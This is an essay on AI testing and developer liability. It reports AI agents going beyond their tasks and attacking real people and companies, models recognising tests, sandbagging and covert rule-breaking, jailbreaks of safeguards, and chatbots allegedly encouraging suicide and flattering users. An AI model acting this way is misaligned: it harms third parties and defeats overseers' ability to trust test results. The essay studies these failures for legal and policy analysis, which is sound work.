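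Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It says none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of requests. Another company then reported a way round the safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says researchers at Amazon found it. An official told Axios, in a second *Scoop* (2026), that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release before it sent the letter.

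Anthropic regarded the finding as trivial. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government never published its analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had seen something worse. Whoever was right, the government did not treat its earlier testing as settling whether Fable 5 was safe to sell, so it would be strange to ask a court to treat such tests as more final than the government does.

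The legal basis for the suspension was shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau privately tell one company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreign national. The other lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

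A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" it. Fable 5's users see its answers but never its code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Under the bureau's own past rules, cloud computing was a service outside the regulations, and merely potential access was not a release. The government's best reply is that foreign rivals can extract much of Fable's ability by training their own models on millions of its answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the rules also exclude ordinary finished software, even though a rival can take it apart to learn how it works.

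Lawfare was more sympathetic, calling the export-control theory at least "facially plausible". The Harvard argument seems stronger on the text of the rules, although courts tend to give the executive more leeway on national security. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that users regained access on 1 July.

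OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. It planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 in late June but limited it to selected partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, describes these events as licensing in practice, and so does *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative Foundation for American Innovation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, gave this view some support at a House hearing in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026).

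Developers could argue that if the government can stop a release, it approves any release it allows. Lutnick wrote in a social media post that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But legally, Commerce only lifted a licence requirement for foreign access. It published no finding that the safeguards were adequate or that the model's benefits outweighed its risks to, for example, an American hospital. Federal courts have wanted a formal decision on the specific danger before they let approval defeat a claim, and Lutnick's post falls well short of one.

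When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis of the models, he testified that assessing them was CAISI's job. If developers come to believe that what they show CAISI in a voluntary test could lead to a ban, they will have a new reason to show it less.

### Staff, money and time

The fair comparison is with the part of the FDA that reviews prescription drugs, since the agency also regulates food, cosmetics, tobacco and much else. Companies pay about $1.5 billion a year in fees towards drug review, and Congress adds tax money. The drug review programme had roughly 5,000 full-time staff before the government cut the FDA's workforce in 2025. A company that submitted a new drug with clinical data in the year to September 2026 paid a fee of about $4.7 million, whether or not the FDA approved the drug.

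AISI is well funded by the standards of AI testing. In 2025 it reported a budget of around £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff. By the end of that year it had tested more than 30 frontier models. CAISI has much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it for 2026, slightly more than the fees for two drug applications. CAISI had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, partly because it can borrow people and facilities from other agencies and get companies such as Scale AI to help build its tests.

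The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive order provided no new money. The Brennan Center adds that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for setting up the classified tests, had lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration.

The gap in time is about as wide. The FDA usually aims to decide on a drug with a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting the application for review, or within six months for a priority drug. Before that, it takes up to 60 days to decide whether to accept the application, which itself follows years of trials. AISI's testing tiers run from days to several weeks, and the federal framework allows 30 days.

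These figures overstate the difference in that the FDA's programme also inspects factories, reviews changes to old drugs and monitors side effects, while AISI does nothing comparable. But they also understate it, because they leave out what companies spend on evidence. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main cost of approval regulation is the experiments companies run before the regulator decides, and a single large trial can cost far more than the FDA's fee. The $4.7 million fee pays people to check evidence that the company has already spent years producing, whereas AISI and CAISI have to produce much of theirs from their own budgets.

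Legislators could therefore get better evidence without building an AI agency with 5,000 employees. They could require developers to run and pay for specified tests, and they could give CAISI enough staff to check the work. The FDA's timetable would be hard to copy. A ten-month review of GPT-5.5 that began in the spring of 2026 would still have been running in December, but OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June.

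### Where the AI testers do better

The FDA depends heavily on trials that the maker designs and runs. A company can pick a comparison drug that makes its own look good, and may hold trial records that the regulator does not see. AISI and CAISI choose their own tests and see the model's answers directly. A government result on whether a model can break into a simulated network deserves more trust than a developer's own report.

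AI testers try to make the product fail, whereas most drug trials measure what happens when patients take a drug roughly as directed. Red-teamers look for the worst thing a model will do for a skilled and persistent attacker, and government testers can draw on secret intelligence about what real attackers are trying to do. The closest equivalent in drug regulation is testing whether people can crush and snort a painkiller designed to prevent that.

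Models are also easier to experiment on than drugs. Testers can give the same model the same task a thousand times, change one detail and run it again overnight, without putting a patient at risk. They also put a lot of work into some questions. The teams that attacked Fable 5's safeguards spent thousands of hours, compared with about 1,200 hours for each full device review mentioned in *Lohr*, although Anthropic did not say how much of the work government staff did.

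These are good reasons for a jury to consider CAISI's findings, but they apply only to the hazards CAISI tested, and only if the jury can see the findings. When the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes its reviewers' reports, so an injured patient's lawyer can read about their concerns. The equivalent report on Selwood's model may be held only by CAISI and Selwood.

### Should there be an FDA for AI?

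The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus proposed "an FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI to Congress in 2023, and others have suggested licences for developing models, releasing them or running large data centres. Ezell and Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, doubt that drug approval would transfer easily to AI. They argue that it works under conditions that AI may not meet. They do not rule it out, and they take no position on whether drug approval itself is a good system.

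One condition is a clearly defined product. A drug is a particular molecule, and data from thousands of patients all concern it. AI developers keep changing their models, and customers add tools and further training that can make a model more dangerous. It is hard to say when a changed model becomes a new one, or which models are risky enough to need approval. This objection has become stronger since 2024, because computing thresholds such as the one in SB 3444 are already outdated and the August framework reportedly left "state of the art" undefined.

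Drug reviewers also have a reasonably complete list of what can go wrong. They know to look for liver damage, for example, and have decades of statistics on it. With AI, experts may be unable to estimate the probability of a known danger, and there may be other dangers they haven't thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teamers have the same weakness, because they mostly test for dangers that somebody has already imagined.

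A regulator also has to know who is making the product and what tests they have done. Drug companies register their trials, and insurers and pharmacies make it hard to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale. AI developers can keep their models and test results to themselves. Carpenter and Ezell thought the huge cost of computing might limit the field to a few companies that a regulator could watch. They also saw that more efficient training could bring in many more, which is now the bigger worry because the computing needed for leading models has fallen.

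Other critics would object to an FDA for AI even if it were practical. Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer argue that it would slow useful technology and that existing tools, including lawsuits, can deal with the harms. Economists have long complained that the FDA itself delays useful drugs, because patients who die waiting for a good drug are less visible than those killed by a bad one. The Center for American Progress fears that a president who controls releases could favour some companies, holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's. It still wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process.

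Carpenter and Ezell's objections seem strongest against a general licence covering everything a model might do. They are weaker against approval that covers only a few well-defined dangers, such as help with nerve agents, because testers can at least describe those harms and build repeatable tests for them.

The same objections apply to a liability shield based on testing. If nobody can define the model or list its dangers well enough for an agency to approve it, a legislature cannot safely use a test of that model to block claims over any harm it later causes. A shield is arguably riskier than approval, because a regulator can withdraw its approval of a bad product, but a person whose claim the shield has blocked gets no compensation.

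Thierer's case against licensing also depends on leaving people free to sue, as did the FDA's system for most of its history. Carpenter and Ezell count the tort system among the institutions that developed around drug approval and help keep doctors and manufacturers careful. A developer given immunity in return for a CAISI test would face neither the FDA's demands for proof nor the lawsuits that most critics of an FDA for AI would rely on instead.

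## How much can a test before release miss?

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot show that the model lacks one. A model that fails to break into a simulated company network may be unable to do it, or the testers may have given it too little time, computing power or help. A capability test therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, and the model may be able to do a lot more once criminals have worked with it for a few months.

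Tests of safeguards can likewise prove that a weakness exists, but failing to find one may only mean that the testers stopped too soon. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI said its red-teamers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. They needed about ten minutes to find one that produced help with biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later. The safeguards had improved greatly, but testers who stopped after six hours would have missed the second model's jailbreak.

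### Computing budgets and tools

Government testers have a model for days or weeks, while criminals can use it for as long as it is on sale. The extra time matters partly because a model can keep working. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI researchers measured this by having seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, attack two simulated networks. Fully breaking into the first, which imitated a company's network, took 32 steps. The second imitated an industrial control system and took seven.

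The researchers varied how many tokens, or short chunks of text, each model could read and write before it had to stop. Raising this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Multiplying the budget by a given factor brought roughly the same gain each time, and the researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off. The gains required no skill from the person running the model, who only had to pay for more computing.

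If a model's performance is still rising when the test's token budget runs out, its score partly reflects the size of that budget. Suppose CAISI stops a test at 10 million tokens and reports that a model completed a third of an attack. That result is accurate for 10 million tokens, but a criminal gang that expects to extort millions of dollars from a hospital group can afford to use more.

Giving a model realistic tools during a test can itself be dangerous. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests, since a real attacker would have it. In August 2026, the institute reported that agents in a small number of runs had gone well beyond their assigned task and used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume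 most testing, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring.

Those precautions seem clearly right, but they could make the lower bound looser. A model tested without access to the open internet may fail at a task that a criminal's copy would complete. The pause matters too, because a developer that launched a model in September might have had an AISI agreement in good standing but no high-risk cyber test.

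### The Zero Energy result

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It had stronger security controls, and nobody had planted a way in for the models to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

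Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A shorter time limit would have changed AISI's results even with the same models and network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so with a five-hour limit, AISI would have recorded its 12 successes as failures. With a 40-hour limit, AISI would have recorded at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes as failures.

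A misconfiguration also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start. So the result proves only that the models could take over the network from that starting point, not from the one AISI planned. And the simulation had no security team trying to stop them.

The error shows that a test result is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the test ran as the testers think it did. Here the mistake made the task easier. A mistake that made it harder, such as a broken tool or a missing password, would make a model look weaker, and testers might be slower to spot it because the result would look like an ordinary failure. AISI disclosed its error, so outsiders can allow for it. If CAISI made an error in an unpublished test of an American model, the people suing the developer might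 never find out.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, also tested GPT-6 Astra and reached a more reassuring conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI called Zero Energy hardened, and GPT-6 Astra broke into it every time. The two findings may be compatible, because the targets differed and Irregular's may have been tougher. Still, a developer with only Irregular's report could have accurately told a court that independent experts had found no ability to break into well-defended systems.

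### How quickly results go out of date

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". In about eight months, the best models had gone from completing a weakly defended network for the first time to breaking into a hardened one on every finished run. The strongest models now all get full marks on Zero Energy, so it can no longer distinguish between them, and AISI will need a harder test.

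Some tests outside cyber have this problem too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that models' ability to do AI research is getting harder to measure. Anthropic has had the same problem with its own best task-based tests, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

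If GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into Zero Energy with the tools AISI gave it, that result remains true after a stronger model arrives. But people may be able to use the old model in new ways. They may connect it to better software, or have a newer model plan the attack and leave the older one to do part of the work. A statute that protected any developer whose model had failed The Last Ones would also have been tied to a test that its creators replaced within the year.

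New results also change what a court can expect a developer to have foreseen. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after Zero Energy. A developer that launches a similar model in 2027 will find it hard to argue that nobody could have predicted an attack on a competent company. If the hospitals had ignored the warning, the developer could argue that they should have foreseen an attack too.

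### A model that changes after the test

AISI has tested more than one version of Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier version completed The Last Ones, a 32-step hack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one in 6 of 10. Customers would have seen the same model name for both versions.

With only ten attempts, a gap at least that wide would appear by luck about a quarter of the time even if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Together, the results suggest that the update made a real difference.

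Suppose Selwood, the imaginary developer in the hospital case, had sent CAISI the earlier version and sold the later one. Selwood could truthfully say that CAISI had tested its model, and the hospitals would reply that CAISI had tested a different model with the same name. A jury can resolve that dispute if the test is only evidence, but a statute that protects "the evaluated model" has to specify how much a model may change before it loses protection.

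Safeguards can also change or fail. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter meant to catch dangerous requests or answers. The same blog post says the company then judged that the past risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons had been higher than it had thought. A test in the weeks before launch could not have shown that a filter would be missing, or would stop covering something, months later.

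### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use can lead testers to overestimate how safely it behaves. Similarly, a police officer who only sees drivers from a marked car will overestimate how carefully people drive, because drivers slow down when they spot the car.

AI models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human volunteers scored 0.92. Both models and people found tests easier to recognise when the model was acting as an agent than when it was chatting. This is a problem because many of the most important government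 tests use agents.

Recognizing a test does no harm unless the model then behaves differently. Schoen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research. They trained models not to take "covert actions", such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information from the user, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Further experiments showed that believing this made the models take fewer covert actions, and not believing it made them take more. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test, and might not carry over to real use.

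How much test recognition matters depends on the claim. In the hospital case a criminal told the model what to do, so the important questions were whether it could carry out the attack and whether the safeguards would stop him. A model that recognises a hacking exercise will usually still try to complete it. Test recognition is a much bigger problem if the claim is that a model did something harmful by itself, as in one part of Illinois's SB 3444. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking.

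A model could also fail a capability test on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by AISI researchers, examined whether testers would notice. One team trained five models, some of which hid part of their ability under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably.

The second team had one technique that consistently restored a sandbagging model's full performance, which was to train it on a single correct example of the task. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Testers also need permission to retrain the model, which is deeper access than being able to send it questions.

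### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Developers combine these tests into a broader argument that a model is safe enough to use, and outside reviewers have sometimes examined that argument closely. In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it thought the model might have weakened the results by recognising that it was being tested, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR's confidence also rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which is evidence that no test before release can supply.

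METR was more critical in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' or users' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because its training or safeguards would have prevented it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

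That conclusion is fragile because it depends on the models having limited abilities, and tests can only put a lower bound on abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Even if the July models were as limited as they seemed, the same argument may not work for their successors.

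Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and METR said its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. METR had much more access, including extensive private data, for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different part of the report, on the risks of AI automating AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and the private data did not settle whether they had.

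Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that METR's October review questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff would quote the criticism and the developer would quote the conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the problem extends beyond any one report, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She writes that it is hard to tell whether a good score on a company's tests means that training made the model better behaved or only taught it to game them.

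These reviews concern a developer's own safety case, and METR is not a government body, but AISI and CAISI face the same difficulties with the same models. The public knows about the weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence because Anthropic let someone write about them.

### What a clean result is worth

Testing is still useful because a clean result should make everyone less worried about a model, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

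Imagine 1,000 new models, of which 100 can carry out a serious cyber-attack. The chance that any one of them has the ability is 10% before testing. Suppose the test detects the ability in 70% of the models that have it. It catches 70 and misses 30. Suppose also that it gives a false alarm for 5% of the models that lack the ability, perhaps because of a setup error like the one at AISI. It wrongly flags 45 of those 900 models and clears the other 855. Among all the models with a clean result, the share that can carry out the attack is

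30 ÷ (30 + 855) ≈ 3.4%.

If the test detects only 40% of the dangerous models, it misses 60 of them, and the share becomes

60 ÷ (60 + 855) ≈ 6.6%.

So a clean result cuts the chance by about two-thirds if it comes from the better test and by about a third if it comes from the weaker one, though the two reports to the developer might look identical.

The difference could decide a negligence case. Recall Learned Hand's rule that a developer is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Say that Selwood's model had a clean result, and that extra safeguards costing $2 million would have stopped the $400 million attack. Say too that if the model had the ability, there was a one-in-ten chance that somebody would use it for such an attack. Before the test, the expected loss was

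10% × 10% × $400 million = $4 million,

so Selwood should have paid for the safeguards. After a clean result from the better test the expected loss is about $1.4 million, and skipping them was reasonable. After a clean result from the weaker test it is about $2.6 million, and skipping them was negligent.

A court would need to know the detection rate to tell these cases apart, and neither AISI nor CAISI publishes one for its tests. The sandbagging study gives a little evidence, but it involved five models that researchers had altered on purpose, so it can't establish a detection rate for ordinary frontier models.

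The starting chance matters just as much. A figure of 10% might be sensible for a small model whose predecessors were poor hackers, but it would be far too low for the successor to a model that had solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12. If the starting chance is 50%, even the better test leaves a 24% chance that a model with a clean result has the ability. A legal rule that gave every clean result the same weight would therefore be most wrong about the most capable models, which are the ones people worry about.

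### No failures in 300 attempts

Tests of safeguards often produce a count instead of a yes or no. Suppose testers send Selwood's model 300 harmful requests and it refuses every one. It is tempting to conclude that the safeguards work. But if the model really gives in to a fraction p of such requests, the chance that it refuses 300 in a row is

(1 − p)^300.

A model that fails on about 1% of the requests it should refuse would have a 5% chance of a perfect score on the test. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about one in a hundred. At that rate, someone who made 100 such requests would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

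Agent tests involve far fewer attempts because each one can take hours or days. By the same reasoning, a model that fails a simulated attack ten times out of ten could still have a success rate as high as 26%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would total less than $1,700.

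Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers will do, but neither assumption is likely to hold. Testers who try 300 variations on one idea learn a lot about that idea but little about others, and criminals don't pick requests at random.

For this reason, a refusal rate can make a model seem safer than it is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, and OpenAI has other safeguards that watch for suspicious use. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once.

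### Drug trials miss harms too

People who favour protecting developers from lawsuits can fairly reply that no product test catches everything, so a law that required such a test could never protect anyone. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can miss a side effect that affects one in 1,000, which could mean thousands of cases once millions of people take the drug. Trials also tend to leave out patients who are very old or have several illnesses, who may well take the drug later. The FDA approves drugs anyway, and for some medical devices its approval protects the maker from most claims.

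Drug approval misses some safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments for a median of nearly 12 years. Safety problems led to a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) or a public safety notice for 71 of them, or 32%. Only three of the 222 were withdrawn.

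Those numbers are uncomfortable for the FDA, but they are public. Researchers can count how many approved drugs later received warnings, and they can estimate how rare a side effect had to be for a trial of a given size to miss it. Nobody can make similar calculations for tests by AISI or CAISI, because many of the results are secret, no public register links them to later harm, and criminals who have used a model successfully have good reason to hide it.

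AI testers do report one part of their error. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for the Chinese model's success rate on a hacking benchmark. The interval accounts for luck in a limited number of attempts, but not for a small computing budget, a missing tool or a model that holds back, all of which can make the measured rate too low. Chance is a large source of error in drug trials, and a bigger trial reduces it. Repeating an AI test ten times as often would also reduce the error from chance, but would not correct these other problems.

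The comparison with drugs also helps developers less than they might hope. Wyeth's drug had FDA approval and had been on the market for 45 years, but this did not protect the company from Diana Levine's lawsuit.

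## Do the tests cover the harms that people sue over?

The tests mostly don't cover the harms that people sue over. Government testers check whether AI models can help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, while most of the people suing OpenAI say that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide, fed a delusion or gave dangerous medical advice. The harms tested for and the harms in lawsuits began to overlap in July 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Several states have since sued over the break-in.

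### What each programme tests

CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, though NIST gives no full list of the hazards its testing agreements cover. CAISI also tests foreign models, usually after release because their makers have no agreement with it. Those tests have sometimes gone beyond security. In 2025, CAISI measured how often models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated Beijing's political claims. It has not published a comparable test of how American chatbots treat distressed users.

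The White House's August framework covers only hacking, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

AISI has the widest scope. It tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks and measures the strength of safeguards. It also tests for behaviour that could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop them. In November 2025 AISI reported such tests on three Claude models, including a version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. In April 2026 it described how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

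AISI also studies how chatbots influence people, which is much closer to what the lawsuits are about. It has published research on political persuasion, including a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, on whether chatbots admit to being AI, and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But this research covers chatbots in general, while a routine pre-release test gives a developer information about one model shortly before launch. A court could not infer from a paper on sycophancy that AISI had checked the latest ChatGPT for it. AISI may also run some pre-release tests for these behaviors without publishing them.

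### The states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and left children addicted to it. Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he pushed out the model GPT-4o without enough safety review. The state's claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability for a defective design.

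Florida alleges, among other things, that OpenAI was negligent because it did not test ChatGPT's safety adequately, and that it deceived the public by claiming that it had. Florida law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so 100,000 violations could cost OpenAI up to $1 billion. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, but a court would have to decide what counts as one violation.

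Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately in their own courts under consumer protection law. Nebraska, for example, also sued under a statute on the design of online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states allege ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked other companies and misleading people about its safety testing.

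*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the states' complaints may have happened before then. The watchdog group Common Sense Media says that some of the new protections do not work as intended. On the agents, OpenAI said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing else close to the July break-in. It had already denied responsibility for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which Florida was investigating. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), OpenAI's position is that ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources.

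These cases are at an early stage, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true. More states may sue, since Fortune (2026) reported in June that several had subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of user safety.

### The private lawsuits

Many of the private cases are in San Francisco, where Judge Ethan Schulman is handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Most allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

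One lawsuit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, announced the suit in October with two others. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the chatbot had made his son believe someone with his character was bound to suffer.

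OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If Schulman agrees, the strict product liability claims would probably fail, but the negligence claims could continue. OpenAI also disputes causation. In an earlier case over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, it denied that ChatGPT was the cause and said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Other people are suing over medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor says the chatbot's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to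 attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

People suing for defamation have had less success. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any loss.

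### Why a hacking test says little about a suicide

The FDA approves a drug only for particular uses, so its approval of a painkiller for adults with back pain is little evidence that the drug is safe for babies. Similarly, a test of whether a model can break into a computer network does not show whether the model will encourage a lonely teenager to kill himself.

AI tests are also narrower than drug trials, and this difference matters more for these lawsuits. Doctors running a trial record whatever goes wrong with the patients, including unexpected problems, so a trial of a heart drug can reveal that it causes depression. Testers running a hacking exercise give the model only hacking tasks, so they would not find out that it reinforces users' delusions, however many times they repeated the exercise.

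OpenAI could still try to use its work with CAISI and AISI to show that it is a careful company, but US courts generally do not let a defendant prove that it was careful about one thing by showing that it was careful about another. The tests are more relevant to the deception claims, because OpenAI could show that outsiders tested its models. That would only partly answer the states, which complain that the testing was inadequate. If a developer advertised its CAISI tests as proof that a chatbot was safe for families, the advertising might even help a state prove deception.

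AISI's research could also help claimants. A paper published before the harm, showing that chatbots flatter their users, is some evidence that the developer should have foreseen the danger. AISI announced its sycophancy paper on 28 April 2026, after the conversations in the Habib case, so it can't show what OpenAI should have known at the time.

| Harm | Has a government body published a test for it? | Would the result bear on the claim? |
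|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | No | There is no result to use |
| Feeding delusions | Only AISI's general research on sycophancy | It might help show that the danger was foreseeable |
| Dangerous medical advice | No | There is no result to use |
| Helping to plan a shooting | No; the weapons tests cover chemical and biological attacks | Very little |
| Defamation | No | There is no result to use |
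| Misleading claims about safety testing | A model test does not measure this | Yes, as proof of which tests took place |
| An agent hacking outsiders during a test | Yes for hacking ability; AISI also tests for unauthorised actions | Partly: it shows what the developer should have expected |
| A criminal using a released model for a cyber-attack, as in the Selwood example | Yes | Yes |

### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

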